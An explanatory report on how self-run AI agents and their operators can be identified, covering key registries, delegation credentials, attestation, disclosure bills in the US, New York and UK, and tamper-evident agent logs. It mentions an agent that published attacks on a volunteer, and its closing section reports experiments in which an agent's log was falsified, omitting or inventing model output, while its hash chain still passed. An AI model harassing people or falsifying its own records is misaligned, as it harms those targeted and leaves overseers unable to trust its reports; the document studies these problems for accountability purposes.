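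A self-run agent has no platform to issue its identifier, so another issuer has to. Singh's draft describes one candidate, a registry that publishes public keys for many operators while each keeps its own private key. Singh proposes this because many individuals run agents from home connections or short-lived servers and have no website on which to publish a key. Before listing a key, the registry has the operator sign a random number, which proves that the operator holds the matching private key.

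A registry could offer several levels of assurance. The lowest shows only possession of the key, a higher one adds control of a web domain, and the highest adds a verified legal identity. Only the highest would reliably have identified the person operating MJ Rathbun, and only if that person had enrolled. Singh also recommends a separate web address for each operator, because at least one large checking programme treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent, so one spammer could ruin the reputation of everyone listed. The working group has not adopted Singh's individual proposal, and Singh has a stake in it as the developer of software for such registries.

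*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines an agent card as a file in which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would include more, such as links to the agent's past incidents and to the identifiers of any agents it created.

Cryptography can show that such a card wasn't altered in transit, that its stated author signed it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it, but not that its contents are true. Chan and Kolt's group give the example of OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model. The author of a self-run agent's card is usually the operator, so the card is only the operator's own signed statement.

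An independent certifier could check the claims, but certifiers have their own incentives. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues add that it does little good to certify companies if many people modify and run their own agents.

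Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, thinks that listing trustworthy software is more realistic than trying to detect everything harmful. Riley's organisation, the Data Transfer Initiative, runs a registry that looks into who is behind a piece of software and how it handles personal data. This could help someone choose agent software, but it would provide little information about a particular OpenClaw agent, because the agent's conduct depends heavily on the model and instructions its operator picks.

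### Delegation credentials

Knowing who runs an agent does not show what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential to show those permissions. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar app read a traveller's bookings from an airline, and on OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one site with an account from another, such as Google.

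The operator logs in with one of these providers and registers the agent there. The agent then works with three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token, which the provider signs, represents the operator and is the same as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent and may list its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the operator signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. It should also carry an expiry time or an address where services can find out whether the operator has withdrawn it.

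A service checks that the tokens are valid and belong together, and that the request falls within the permission. If an agent were buying a flight, for instance, the booking site would store the operator's card and enforce the spending limit in the token, so the agent would not need the card number in its instructions.

South and colleagues find it easier to limit what an agent can access than what it may try to achieve. An ordinary program can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, but a task like "draft a financial report" has no sharp boundary. They suggest having a language model translate the operator's wishes into formal rules for the operator to approve. People may miss errors in these rules or approve them without reading them. But if the service enforces the rules, they still hold when a malicious web page tricks the agent.

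The scheme does not need a platform. South and colleagues consider it feasible for self-hosted agents, although they describe an organisation with its own system for managing staff identities. A private operator could use an ordinary email account. The credential would then identify only that account, which the operator could have opened under an invented name. The login provider would also learn which services the agent visits, a loss of privacy that other credential designs are meant to prevent.

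Later work narrows the permissions. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation applies to the exact contents of a transaction. Agents also hand tasks to other agents, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews credentials whose cryptography stops an agent from passing on more authority than it received. In VERA, one of the designs reviewed, an agent authorised by several parties stays accessible after one of them withdraws its permission, as long as another, independent permission remains valid. Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to separate specifications.

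### NIST's work on company agents

Identifying agents is easier for companies, since they often control both the agent and the systems it uses. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Standards groups have mostly responded by treating agents like any other program on a company's servers and giving each one a certificate. The certificate names the company's own trust domain, so it is far more useful inside the company than outside it. A hobbyist could set up a trust domain too, but nobody else would have a reason to rely on it.

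The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this company version. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. NIST's announcement (2026) lists questions on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny an action they took. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the planned result is a practical guide for enterprises and a demonstration using commercially available products.

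NIST has since published a summary of the comments. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it will now release material and take feedback on a rolling basis. A guide like this could help a firm that runs a hiring agent on its own server record which agent did what. It is less relevant to someone running OpenClaw at home, because they have no IT department to issue the certificates.

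### Proofs about running software

Keys and names provide no information about the program that uses them. One remedy is attestation, in which a chip in the computer takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the result with a key from the chip's maker. Chan and colleagues wrote in *Visibility into AI Agents* that such methods might be necessary to give each deployed agent its own reliable identifier.

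*Binding Agent ID* (2025) identifies an agent by its program file. The program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that this exact program generated the output. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing private data, and a substituted program would fail the check. The design also checks the operator's biometrics and keeps identity records on a blockchain. Its developers built a working prototype.

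The operator of a self-run agent such as OpenClaw can rewrite its instructions in SOUL.md or switch to another model without changing the program file. A useful proof would therefore have to cover the instructions and the model as well as the program, but proving every step of a large language model's computation takes far more computing than running the model. If the model runs on a host's servers, the operator's machine cannot prove what happened there, so the host would have to sign its replies.

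Even a complete proof would need interpretation. Fine-tuning an open-weight model changes its fingerprint, but the new fingerprint does not show whether the operator taught the model medical vocabulary or removed its safeguards. Honest operators who update their software every week would also produce a new fingerprint each time.

### What an operator can do to an identifier

The simplest way to defeat any of these identifiers is to leave it off. An operator who controls the agent software can delete a header or stop presenting a credential, and the request then looks like most other traffic. Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since the sender might be a person using a browser or a harmless program that doesn't support the protocol. Leaving off an identifier disadvantages the operator only where services refuse or slow down unmarked agents.

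*IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which a user starts an agent that creates several others to make scam phone calls, and the police trace them back to the user through the links between their identifiers. Chan and colleagues concede that the scammer could avoid the system by running the agents privately. They suggest that telephone companies could respond by requiring an identifier before connecting a call.

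Copying is harder to notice, because anyone who obtains a private key can produce signatures just as valid as the owner's. An operator may share a key on purpose, much as an adult buys alcohol for a teenager, although the borrower could damage the operator's reputation. Theft is a particular danger for self-run agents, because an add-on with access to an operator's files may be able to read the key. Riley cites researchers who found that 12 to 20% of the add-ons in OpenClaw's public repository and similar collections were malicious.

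Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the directory, but sites keep accepting it until their saved copies of the directory expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. Singh recommends an expiry time of minutes for shared registries. Until the copies expire, the owner may have to answer for spam sent by the thief, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

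If an operator changes an agent's model, every identifier except a software proof stays intact. The translator could replace Claude with a fine-tuned open-weight model, and the invoicing site would still see the same address and a valid signature. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that platforms issue a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes, but for a self-run agent, only the operator can do this. An agent-ID token may name the old model until the operator updates it.

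A verified legal identity makes it harder for an operator to start afresh than the other kinds of identifier do. Anyone can abandon a web address and a key, but an issuer with good records would link the operator's next credential to the same person. Verifying identity still would not prevent the first offence, or show that a registered operator's agent is competent or honest.

### A free, automatic issuer

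If services began to require identifiers, people who run their own agents would need an easy way to get one. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that services would otherwise lock them out or push them towards a platform. It suggests following the model of Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated the issuing of certificates for HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites. A similar issuer could work with agent software, so that OpenClaw might obtain an identifier during installation and attach it to each request. Chan and colleagues left the practical details to later work, and Singh's shared registry comes close to supplying them at its lowest level of assurance.

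HTTPS became normal without any central authority enforcing it, which gives some reason for optimism about agent identifiers. Chan and Kolt's group credit growing awareness of its security benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. Browsers now warn people about sites without HTTPS, which gives every site owner a reason to obtain a certificate, and Let's Encrypt made that cheap and easy. Agent identifiers have had no comparable push so far. HTTPS protects a site's visitors from eavesdroppers as soon as the site adopts it, but an agent's operator gains little from signing requests until many services treat signed requests better.

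Web certificates also show the limits of automatic checks. Let's Encrypt can issue them without staff because it checks one technical fact, whether the applicant controls a domain. A fraudster who registers a domain for a fake bank can therefore get a valid certificate, and visitors will have a secure connection to the fraudster's site. An automatic issuer for agents could likewise check whether an applicant holds a key, but not the applicant's real name or whether they intend to harass someone.

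A free issuer would give a spammer a thousand new identifiers as readily as it gave the translator one, whereas the basic Web Bot Auth arrangement requires an operator to have a website, which takes a little money and effort. Limiting new identifiers per network address or per account would help somewhat. Checking legal identities would help more, but somebody has to pay for the checks, and an applicant without acceptable identity documents could not pass them.

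## Laws and proposals that require disclosure or registration

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain are trying to give operators a reason to attach identifiers that they could otherwise leave off. They are acting mostly at the urging of news publishers who want to know whose software is reading their websites. The bills are about web scraping, the automated copying of pages, but the American bills define the software so broadly that they also cover AI agents, including an agent that one person runs at home.

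People debating these laws confuse three kinds of rule. A disclosure duty requires someone to reveal that software is being used, and sometimes what it is for. A ban on posing as human forbids only pretence, so an agent that does not say what it is may comply. A registration duty requires a name to be entered on a list that an authority or a service can consult. A register of operators is designed to link an agent to a person, whereas disclosure does so only if the law requires the operator's name.

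These rules also bind different people. The EU's disclosure duty falls on whoever designs the system, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who assembles an agent for their own use. New York has already enacted a law that bans posing as human, but only to protect minors. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It binds any person or business that provides a conversational AI system to a user. Someone who runs an agent only for themselves doesn't provide it to anyone else, so the law will seldom apply to self-run agents.

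### The US Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

H.R. 9915, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), defines a bot as any software that visits a website or other online source, to copy its pages or for any other reason. Its examples include AI agents, as well as "client" and "user agent", which in ordinary technical usage cover web browsers. The definition applies regardless of how many pages the software reads, whether anyone makes money from it, or how closely a human supervises it.

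A stealth bot interacts with a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. A bot can fall into this category by not sending a valid and accurate user-agent string, or by not disclosing its specific nature and purpose, including what its operator proposes to do with the content. It must make this disclosure when it requests access, in a format the site can read.

Running a stealth bot is not in itself illegal under the bill, as the lawyer Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, points out. The bill contains two separate prohibitions:

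- Nobody may deploy or direct a stealth bot in a manner "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" the technical or commercial operation of a site.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service". This applies whether or not the site suffers any burden.

Both apply to any "person", with no exception for individuals, hobbyists or non-commercial use, so the bill covers a lone operator. It also covers anyone who causes another party to deploy the bot, such as a firm that hires a contractor to collect data.

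The freelance translator's agent from the earlier examples shows how the two prohibitions differ. If it fetches a form from a client's invoicing site without identifying itself, it is a stealth bot. The translator has not broken the first rule, because one request for a form burdens nobody. The second rule does not require a burden, and any agent that uses a language model has the connection to generative AI that it does require. A prosecutor would struggle to show intent if the agent drives an ordinary browser and the translator just left the browser's default label unchanged. Intent would be much easier to show if the translator had installed a tool that imitates human mouse movements to get past a bot check.

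Neither rule would have helped Scott Shambaugh much. MJ Rathbun did not pose as human, and its one proposed code change and few comments put little burden on GitHub. The bill also calls for the bot's identity but does not state that this includes the name of the person who runs it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Website owners could not sue under the bill. The bill also gives the FTC no power to issue regulations, so courts would have to decide case by case what counts as adequate disclosure.

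The bill is not law. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two months later, Brown found that it was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In November, Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version. The House text would take effect 180 days after enactment.

### New York's crawler bill and its subpoenas

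The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) defines the software similarly, again listing AI agents, but protects only news sites. A site qualifies if it informs the public as a newspaper or broadcaster does, spends substantially on original content, publishes at least monthly, has a process for corrections, and has at least 1,000 monthly users in New York. The publisher need not be in New York. The bill defines an operator as "any individual, partnership, association, firm, or business entity", so it covers a person running an agent at home.

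The software must send a user-agent string that gives the product's name and version and identifies the company behind it. It must also disclose every purpose for which the site's content could be used. An operator breaks the law by deploying noncompliant software in a way that would burden a news site or cause it economic harm.

These requirements suit self-run agents poorly. A hobbyist running OpenClaw could satisfy the first by naming OpenClaw, its version and whoever is behind the project. The newspaper would then know which program was visiting but not who was running it. The second is nearly impossible for a general-purpose agent to meet, because it might use an article to answer a question today and to draft an email next week. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, a note from the law firm ZwillGen, doubt that a user-agent string can hold all the details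 the bill requires.

They also find no guidance on what counts as harm. An agent that summarises an article saves its operator a visit to a page with advertisements, which costs the publisher perhaps a fraction of a cent. Whether that loss counts as economic harm determines whether almost any unlabelled agent that reads the news breaks the law or only large scrapers do.

Only the state attorney general could seek penalties, which could reach $15,000 per day for each violation. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone was injured. The amended bill gives publishers a power to uncover operators' identities but no right to sue for damages, although some early press reports described one.

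A publisher that notices an unlabelled crawler would look up the internet provider behind the crawler's network address. The publisher could then ask a court clerk for a subpoena without filing a lawsuit. The clerk "shall" issue it within a reasonable period, and the provider must preserve relevant evidence and hand over any information it has that is sufficient to identify the suspected violator. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill does not appear to restrict what the publisher does with the name, so the publisher could send a threatening letter or bring some other claim.

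The subpoena would link an agent to a person more directly than any disclosure duty in either American bill, but it works best against people who are not hiding. An agent on a home connection can be traced to a household's internet account, while one behind a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another company's computers, can be traced at first only to that company. If the company keeps no records, it has nothing to disclose. The bill's definition of a service provider refers to carrying or connecting communications, so lawyers could also dispute whether a company that rents out servers must comply. Even with a wider power of this kind, Shambaugh would first have needed GitHub to release the network address.

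The legislature passed the bill on 5 June 2026. It was still awaiting Governor Hochul's signature on 13 October, and no decision appears to have been announced since. It would take effect on the 90th day after becoming law. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that Hochul would wait until after the November election and then probably negotiate changes before signing.

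Governor Hochul's veto of another AI bill on 20 November gives some hint of her thinking. That bill would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate output. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and to possible conflicts with free-speech protections. The crawler bill is narrower because it covers only news sites and only harmful access, but its disclosure duty is just as uniform, since a search engine and a hobbyist would have to give a newspaper the same details.

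### The UK bill

The UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) would require information that the American bills leave out. It is a private member's bill from the Conservative MP Damian Hinds, who worked on it with the News Media Association, a publishers' group. Press Gazette's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* reports that software visiting UK websites would have to declare who operates it, how to contact them and why they want the content.

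Its official title refers to registering the operators of "specified" automated software. Press Gazette describes the register as a voluntary "white list" of operators. Ofcom could publish notices naming those who break the rules. Website owners could sue for damages or an injunction, and courts could order British internet providers to block persistent offenders.

Hinds describes the bill broadly enough to cover someone in Leeds who runs OpenClaw. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone whose bot takes content from a website would "have to say who you are". But the word "specified" leaves room to exempt small operators, and the bill's reach depends heavily on which software is listed. The penalties are also easier to apply to a company than to an individual. Public naming has little effect on an operator who can't be identified,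 and a blocking order stops an agent only until it moves to another network address.

The bill has no legal force. It was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 16 October 2026. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and Tobitt judged this one unlikely to do so. The heads of eight national newspapers have asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill or introduce something similar.

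### Senator Warner's draft and China's identity standard

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a draft with no legal force, would create a registry at the FTC and require large online services to give agents access. Under the stealth-bot bills, operators get nothing in return for complying. If registration brought a right to use a large service through an agent, a private person would gain something by giving their name. That would help only if individuals could register easily, because a registry designed for companies would leave out the hobbyist and probably the translator.

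China addressed agent identity in guidelines in May 2026 and a technical standard in June. Neither is automatically law. Guidelines show companies and officials what the government wants, and Chinese standards are compulsory only if the authorities designate them as such. A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid once a regulator, a state purchaser or a major service requires it, so a person running their own agent would probably encounter the standard through the services the agent uses. Many Chinese services must already verify their users' real identities, so an agent that posts through an ordinary account may be traceable without its own identifier.

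| Measure | Main requirement | Does it cover a lone operator? | Is it binding in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Disclose identity and purpose where access is likely to burden a site; do not pose as human in connection with generative AI | Yes | No, it is before Congress |
| New York crawler bill | Disclose product, company and purposes to news sites | Yes, when the agent visits a news site | No, it lacks the governor's signature |
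| New York chatbot law | Do not present a chatbot as human to minors | Only someone who provides a chatbot to others | Enacted, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| UK automated software bill | Disclose operator, contact details and purpose; optional register | Probably, depending on which software it specifies | No |
| AI AGENT Act draft | FTC registry; access for agents to large services | Not through the access duties | No |
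| China's guidelines and identity standard | Common methods for identifying agents | Mostly through services that adopt them | Not automatically; a standard binds if the state makes it mandatory |

### Registration schemes from scholars

Academic proposals start from accountability, so they pay more attention to the person behind the agent. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the economist Andrew Koh propose registering agents to a person who is legally accountable for them. Someone harmed by an agent would not have to work out who had developed, deployed or instructed it, because a person would already have accepted responsibility. However, a register includes only those who enrol, and operators who expect trouble have the strongest reason not to, unless unregistered agents can do very little.

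Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, favours tiers over a single duty for every agent. Tiers would address an objection to most of the bills, which require the same disclosure from a hobbyist as from a search engine. A tiered law might, for example, require nothing of an agent that sorts its owner's email, a label on one that writes to strangers, and a verified owner for one that moves money. Because the same OpenClaw installation can do all three, the law would have to attach the tier to the action or the permission rather than to the program.

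*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", to which the law would attribute agents' actions. Agents would have to hold credentials tying them to an A-corp, and businesses would have to check those credentials before dealing with an agent. The duty to check distinguishes the scheme from a plain register. A shop or a bank has an address and a reputation, so regulators can inspect it far more easily than they can find an anonymous operator. An agent without a credential would lose customers and suppliers even if nobody identified its owner.

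That protection burdens honest operators and businesses. The translator would need an A-corp, or a place within somebody else's, before the agent could send its first quote. A small firm would need software that can tell a valid credential from an expired one. The scheme also works better for commerce than for speech. A bank can refuse a payment, but when an agent publishes a blog post attacking a volunteer, there is no customer or supplier to check its credential, and the site's host may be the only business that can.

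### What counts as one agent

Any rule that registers agents rather than their operators needs a way to count them. Agents are harder to count than cars, which stay separate and keep the same chassis. An agent combines software, a model, instructions and memory, and an operator can copy or change any of these without changing the others.

Suppose the translator registers one agent on Monday. On Tuesday they copy it, with all its memory, to a second computer, so that one copy can handle quotes and the other unpaid invoices. By Wednesday each copy has stored different emails and edited its own instructions, which makes the second a fork, a copy that now differs from the original. On Thursday each starts five sub-agents, helpers that look up addresses for ten minutes and then shut down.

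Suppose one operator has twelve running programs and two separate long-term memories. A registry could record one agent, two or twelve, depending on whether it counts operators, memories or programs, and ten of the programs will have ended before an official could open the registration form. If all twelve send their prompts to the same hosted model, counting by model also gives one, but that count includes every other customer's agent that uses the model.

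Each count suits some purposes better than others. Someone looking for a party to sue needs to know only the operator. A service must tell the two long-lived copies apart to stop a faulty one without shutting down the translator's whole business. An investigator who wants to know which process sent a threatening invoice may have to identify a sub-agent that no longer exists. Chan and Kolt's group proposed linking parent and child identifiers, which would help the investigator if the operator's software creates the links.

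The choice can also allow cheating or lead to unfair penalties. If a bad record attaches to a single agent, its operator can replace the agent with a new copy that has a clean record. If a fork inherits its parent's record, a harmless copy may be penalized for something the parent did after they separated. A fee for each running program would penalize people who split a task among small helper programs. If the fee were charged per operator instead, one registration could cover ten thousand agents.

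The A-corp avoids some of this by defining the legal entity first. Whatever acts under an A-corp's credentials acts for that A-corp, however many copies are involved. Because an A-corp has money to lose, it also has a reason to keep its credentials away from copies it does not control. The UK bill's register of operators is a simpler solution of the same kind. Both make it possible to identify a legally responsible party before anyone has worked out how to distinguish agents within one operator's fleet, though that still needs to be done.

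The stealth-bot bills mostly avoid counting agents, but it is unclear how to count violations under them. The federal penalty applies to "each violation", and an agent may send thousands of requests in an hour. Martinez and colleagues raise the same question about New York, where a violation could mean a single crawl or a day of crawling. The maximum penalty for the translator's twelve programs could vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what counts as a violation.

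### The publishers' case and EFF's objections

The sponsors present their bills as modest transparency measures. Lee argues, in Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026), that website operators are too often "left in the dark about who is accessing their systems". Publishers also have a commercial interest, because they want to block scrapers that will not pay and negotiate with those that might, and they need to identify a scraper to do either. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, wrote the federal bill. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* reports that 131 organisations are behind a letter supporting the Senate version.

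Publishers pay for extra capacity to serve bots they don't want, because a site has to process a bot's request before it can filter it out. Some bots also retrieve whole articles from behind paywalls. The News Media Association found that commercially available stealth tools could scrape 19 of the 20 biggest British news sites. Sites currently use robots.txt, a file that lists which bots they admit, to turn bots away, but the British newspapers complain in their letter to Burnham that bots ignore it on a mass scale. Pinsent Masons quotes the association's view that disclosure "imposes little burden on bot operators".

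Tobitt cites a widely used finding by the network company Fastly that bots account for 49% of web traffic and that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" includes any harmless program that cannot prove who it is, which describes most self-run agents today. The finding supports the claim that sites do not know who is visiting, but it does not show how much of the traffic does damage. Evidence about industrial scraping also does not show that an agent reading ten pages for its owner causes a comparable problem, though publishers could eventually lose many readers to millions of such agents.

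The best-known opponent is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, a November post for the group, Daly and Noble (2026) accept that malicious or badly configured bots can slow sites down or take them offline, and that AI has made this more common. But they object to unmasking bots in general as the remedy. EFF made the argument in more detail in a July post about the New York bill.

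EFF's main concern is that much useful work depends on bots that do not identify themselves. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. It made its crawlers look like ordinary Firefox browsers so that they would get the same results as shoppers. ProPublica simulated an Amazon customer for a similar investigation. Security researchers crawl sites anonymously to look for threats, and EFF's Privacy Badger does so to find trackers.

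A site that knows who is visiting can shut out its critics. EFF cites Facebook, which closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation. EFF therefore believes compulsory disclosure would let site owners block lawful access to public pages. It also objects that New York's subpoenas would identify people without any evidence that they broke the law.

Some of these examples fall outside the bills. New York's rules would not have applied to The Markup's investigation because Amazon's shop is not a news site. The federal ban on posing as human applies only in connection with generative AI, so it would not cover a conventional crawler. The federal rule on burdensome access might apply to an investigation if a company argued that it harmed "commercial operation", but a modest number of page requests would only weakly support that claim. The objection is much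 stronger when journalists use AI agents for the same work. An agent that poses as a shopper to test for personalised prices would intentionally appear human in connection with a generative model, and the bill has no exemption for journalism or research.

EFF also reads the New York bill as requiring disclosure of who operates a crawler. The text calls for disclosure of the company behind the software product, and a person running OpenClaw is not that company. The subpoena is the greater threat to anonymity because it can be used to obtain the operator's own name.

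The two sides disagree most sharply about whether anonymity causes the damage. EFF argues that the real problem is excessive crawling, and that sites can use technical means to control it regardless of who is responsible. One example is a rate limit, which caps how many pages one visitor may request. But Brown describes reporting by *Digiday* on scrapers that use generic browser labels and residential network addresses. A scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of home connections looks like thousands of readers, none of whom exceeds the limit. Publishers therefore have good reason to want more than rate limits, but the value of the bills depends heavily on enforcement, because these scrapers have little reason to label themselves voluntarily.

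### Would the fines change what operators do?

A simple calculation helps to show which operators such a law could influence. On a purely financial view, an operator gains by complying if

*chance of being traced and fined × size of the fine > cost of complying.*

The table applies this to three invented operators over one year, using the federal bill's maximum penalty of $53,000 for a single violation. The chances and costs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data.

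| | Honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Knows the rule and has nothing to hide | Has never heard of the rule | Runs a scam that a label would expose |
| Cost of complying | $20 of time | $20 of time | $2,000 of lost income |
| Chance of being traced and fined | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000, but assumes it is zero | 1 in 10,000, thanks to a VPN and false names |
| Expected fine | $53 | $53, though the operator imagines $0 | $5.30 |
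| Chance at which complying starts to pay | 1 in 2,650 | 1 in 2,650 | About 1 in 27 |

The honest operator complies, but only by a small margin. A court might fine a first-time offender $1,000 instead of the maximum, which would reduce the expected fine to $1. The assumed chance of a fine may also be too high. Under a 2016 law against ticket-buying bots, the FTC brought only one case in eight years, according to Axios' *Lawmakers hope to crack down on ticket-buying bots* (2025). At that rate, each violator faces a 1-in-1,000 chance per year only if there are 125 violators. With 10,000 violators, the chance would be 1 in 80,000, and the expected fine, even at the maximum, would be 66 cents. Most honest operators who comply will do so because it is the law or because sites treat labelled agents better.

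A larger fine would not deter careless operators, because they imagine no chance of having to pay it. In its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292, NY Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), the technology trade group NetChoice objects that the New York bill has no knowledge requirement. A careless operator could therefore owe a penalty for breaking a rule they had never heard of. The federal ban on posing as human requires intent, so it would spare many such people. A default setting would work better than either. If OpenClaw sent an accurate label unless the user turned it off, careless operators would disclose at least the agent's identity without doing anything, and disclosure would take honest operators almost no effort. Neither American bill expressly requires developers of agent software to provide such a default.

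Malicious operators have little financial reason to comply. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed $20 million before disclosure cost them less than staying hidden. New York's daily penalties add little incentive, since thirty days at $15,000 a day come to $450,000, or an expected cost of $45 at the same odds.

Improving the chance of tracing people would help more than a larger fine, but it would not affect everyone equally. If New York's subpoenas raised that chance to 1 in 100 for people on ordinary home connections, the expected fine for the honest and careless operators, at the federal amount, would rise to $530. It would barely change for the malicious operator behind a VPN. The other way to change the result is to make unlabelled agents less useful, which depends on whether services can detect and refuse them.

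A disclosure law could still help prosecutors after investigators have caught a malicious operator by other means. Proving fraud requires evidence of a lie, a victim and usually an intention to deceive, whereas a missing label may be visible in the service's own records. But the federal bill's first prohibition would also require prosecutors to show that the access was likely to burden the site, which would be difficult for a scam that sends only a few messages.

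## Logs and monitoring by operators, model hosts and cloud providers

Fines deter few operators who cannot be traced, and tracing them depends on records. A self-run agent's operator can keep records of it, as can its model host and cloud provider, if it has them, and the services it uses.

### What a useful log contains

An investigator needs to learn from a log what the agent did, to whom, and with whose permission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives sample entries for an agent that emails documents for a firm. Each entry records the agent's version, the person it acts for, the tool it used, the recipient's address, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time. One entry also names the permission that covered the email. A shared identifier lets an investigator find the same email in other systems' logs.

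Zhao points out that a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could record that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

OpenClaw, by contrast, keeps too much. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis*, OpenClaw's session logs hold full conversation histories, which stay on the user's disk until the user has the program rotate them. A freelance translator's logs, for example, would accumulate clients' letters and contracts that a thief could find. It would be safer to keep a short record of actions for a long time and delete the conversations much sooner.

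### How a chain of hashes reveals later changes

Anyone can edit an ordinary text file without leaving a trace. A hash chain, which links hashes together, makes this harder. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data changes it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents, traces the idea of linking hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

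In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and the program computes

*hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n),*

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The table shows three entries from the translator's agent, with invented and much shortened hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
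| 1 | 09:02, read a request from client A | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:03, emailed client A a quote of €400 | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | 09:40, emailed client B a payment reminder | b290 | 4fd8 |

Suppose the translator later changes €400 to €300. The hash of entry 2 is now, say, 91a3, but entry 3 still contains b290, so a check reveals the mismatch. The translator can hide this by recomputing entries 2 and 3, and the new chain will pass. The translator could also delete entry 3. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that stopped earlier.

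Both tricks fail if someone else already holds the latest hash, 4fd8, and the number of entries. That person does not need to see the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) considers several ways to lodge a hash, including a blockchain, a trusted time-stamping service and a transparency log, which is a public list that only accepts additions. An operator who lodges a hash once a day can still rewrite any entries added since the last one.

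A hash chain doesn't have to keep personal data forever. In aiAuthZ, an operator can erase an entry's encrypted text and the chain still passes its check, because the hashes cover a digest of the content instead of the encrypted text. The translator could delete a client's letter on request and still show that the agent had answered it.

### What a sound chain can still leave out

A hash chain protects only what the software wrote to the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the program falsify the log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

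Logs can have gaps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the program rejected the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections like this left calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The entries in those logs were accurate, but a reader could not tell from them that steps were missing.

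Careful readers often miss small alterations to records. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records, then showed the originals and altered copies separately to language models and to people. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, judging by a majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

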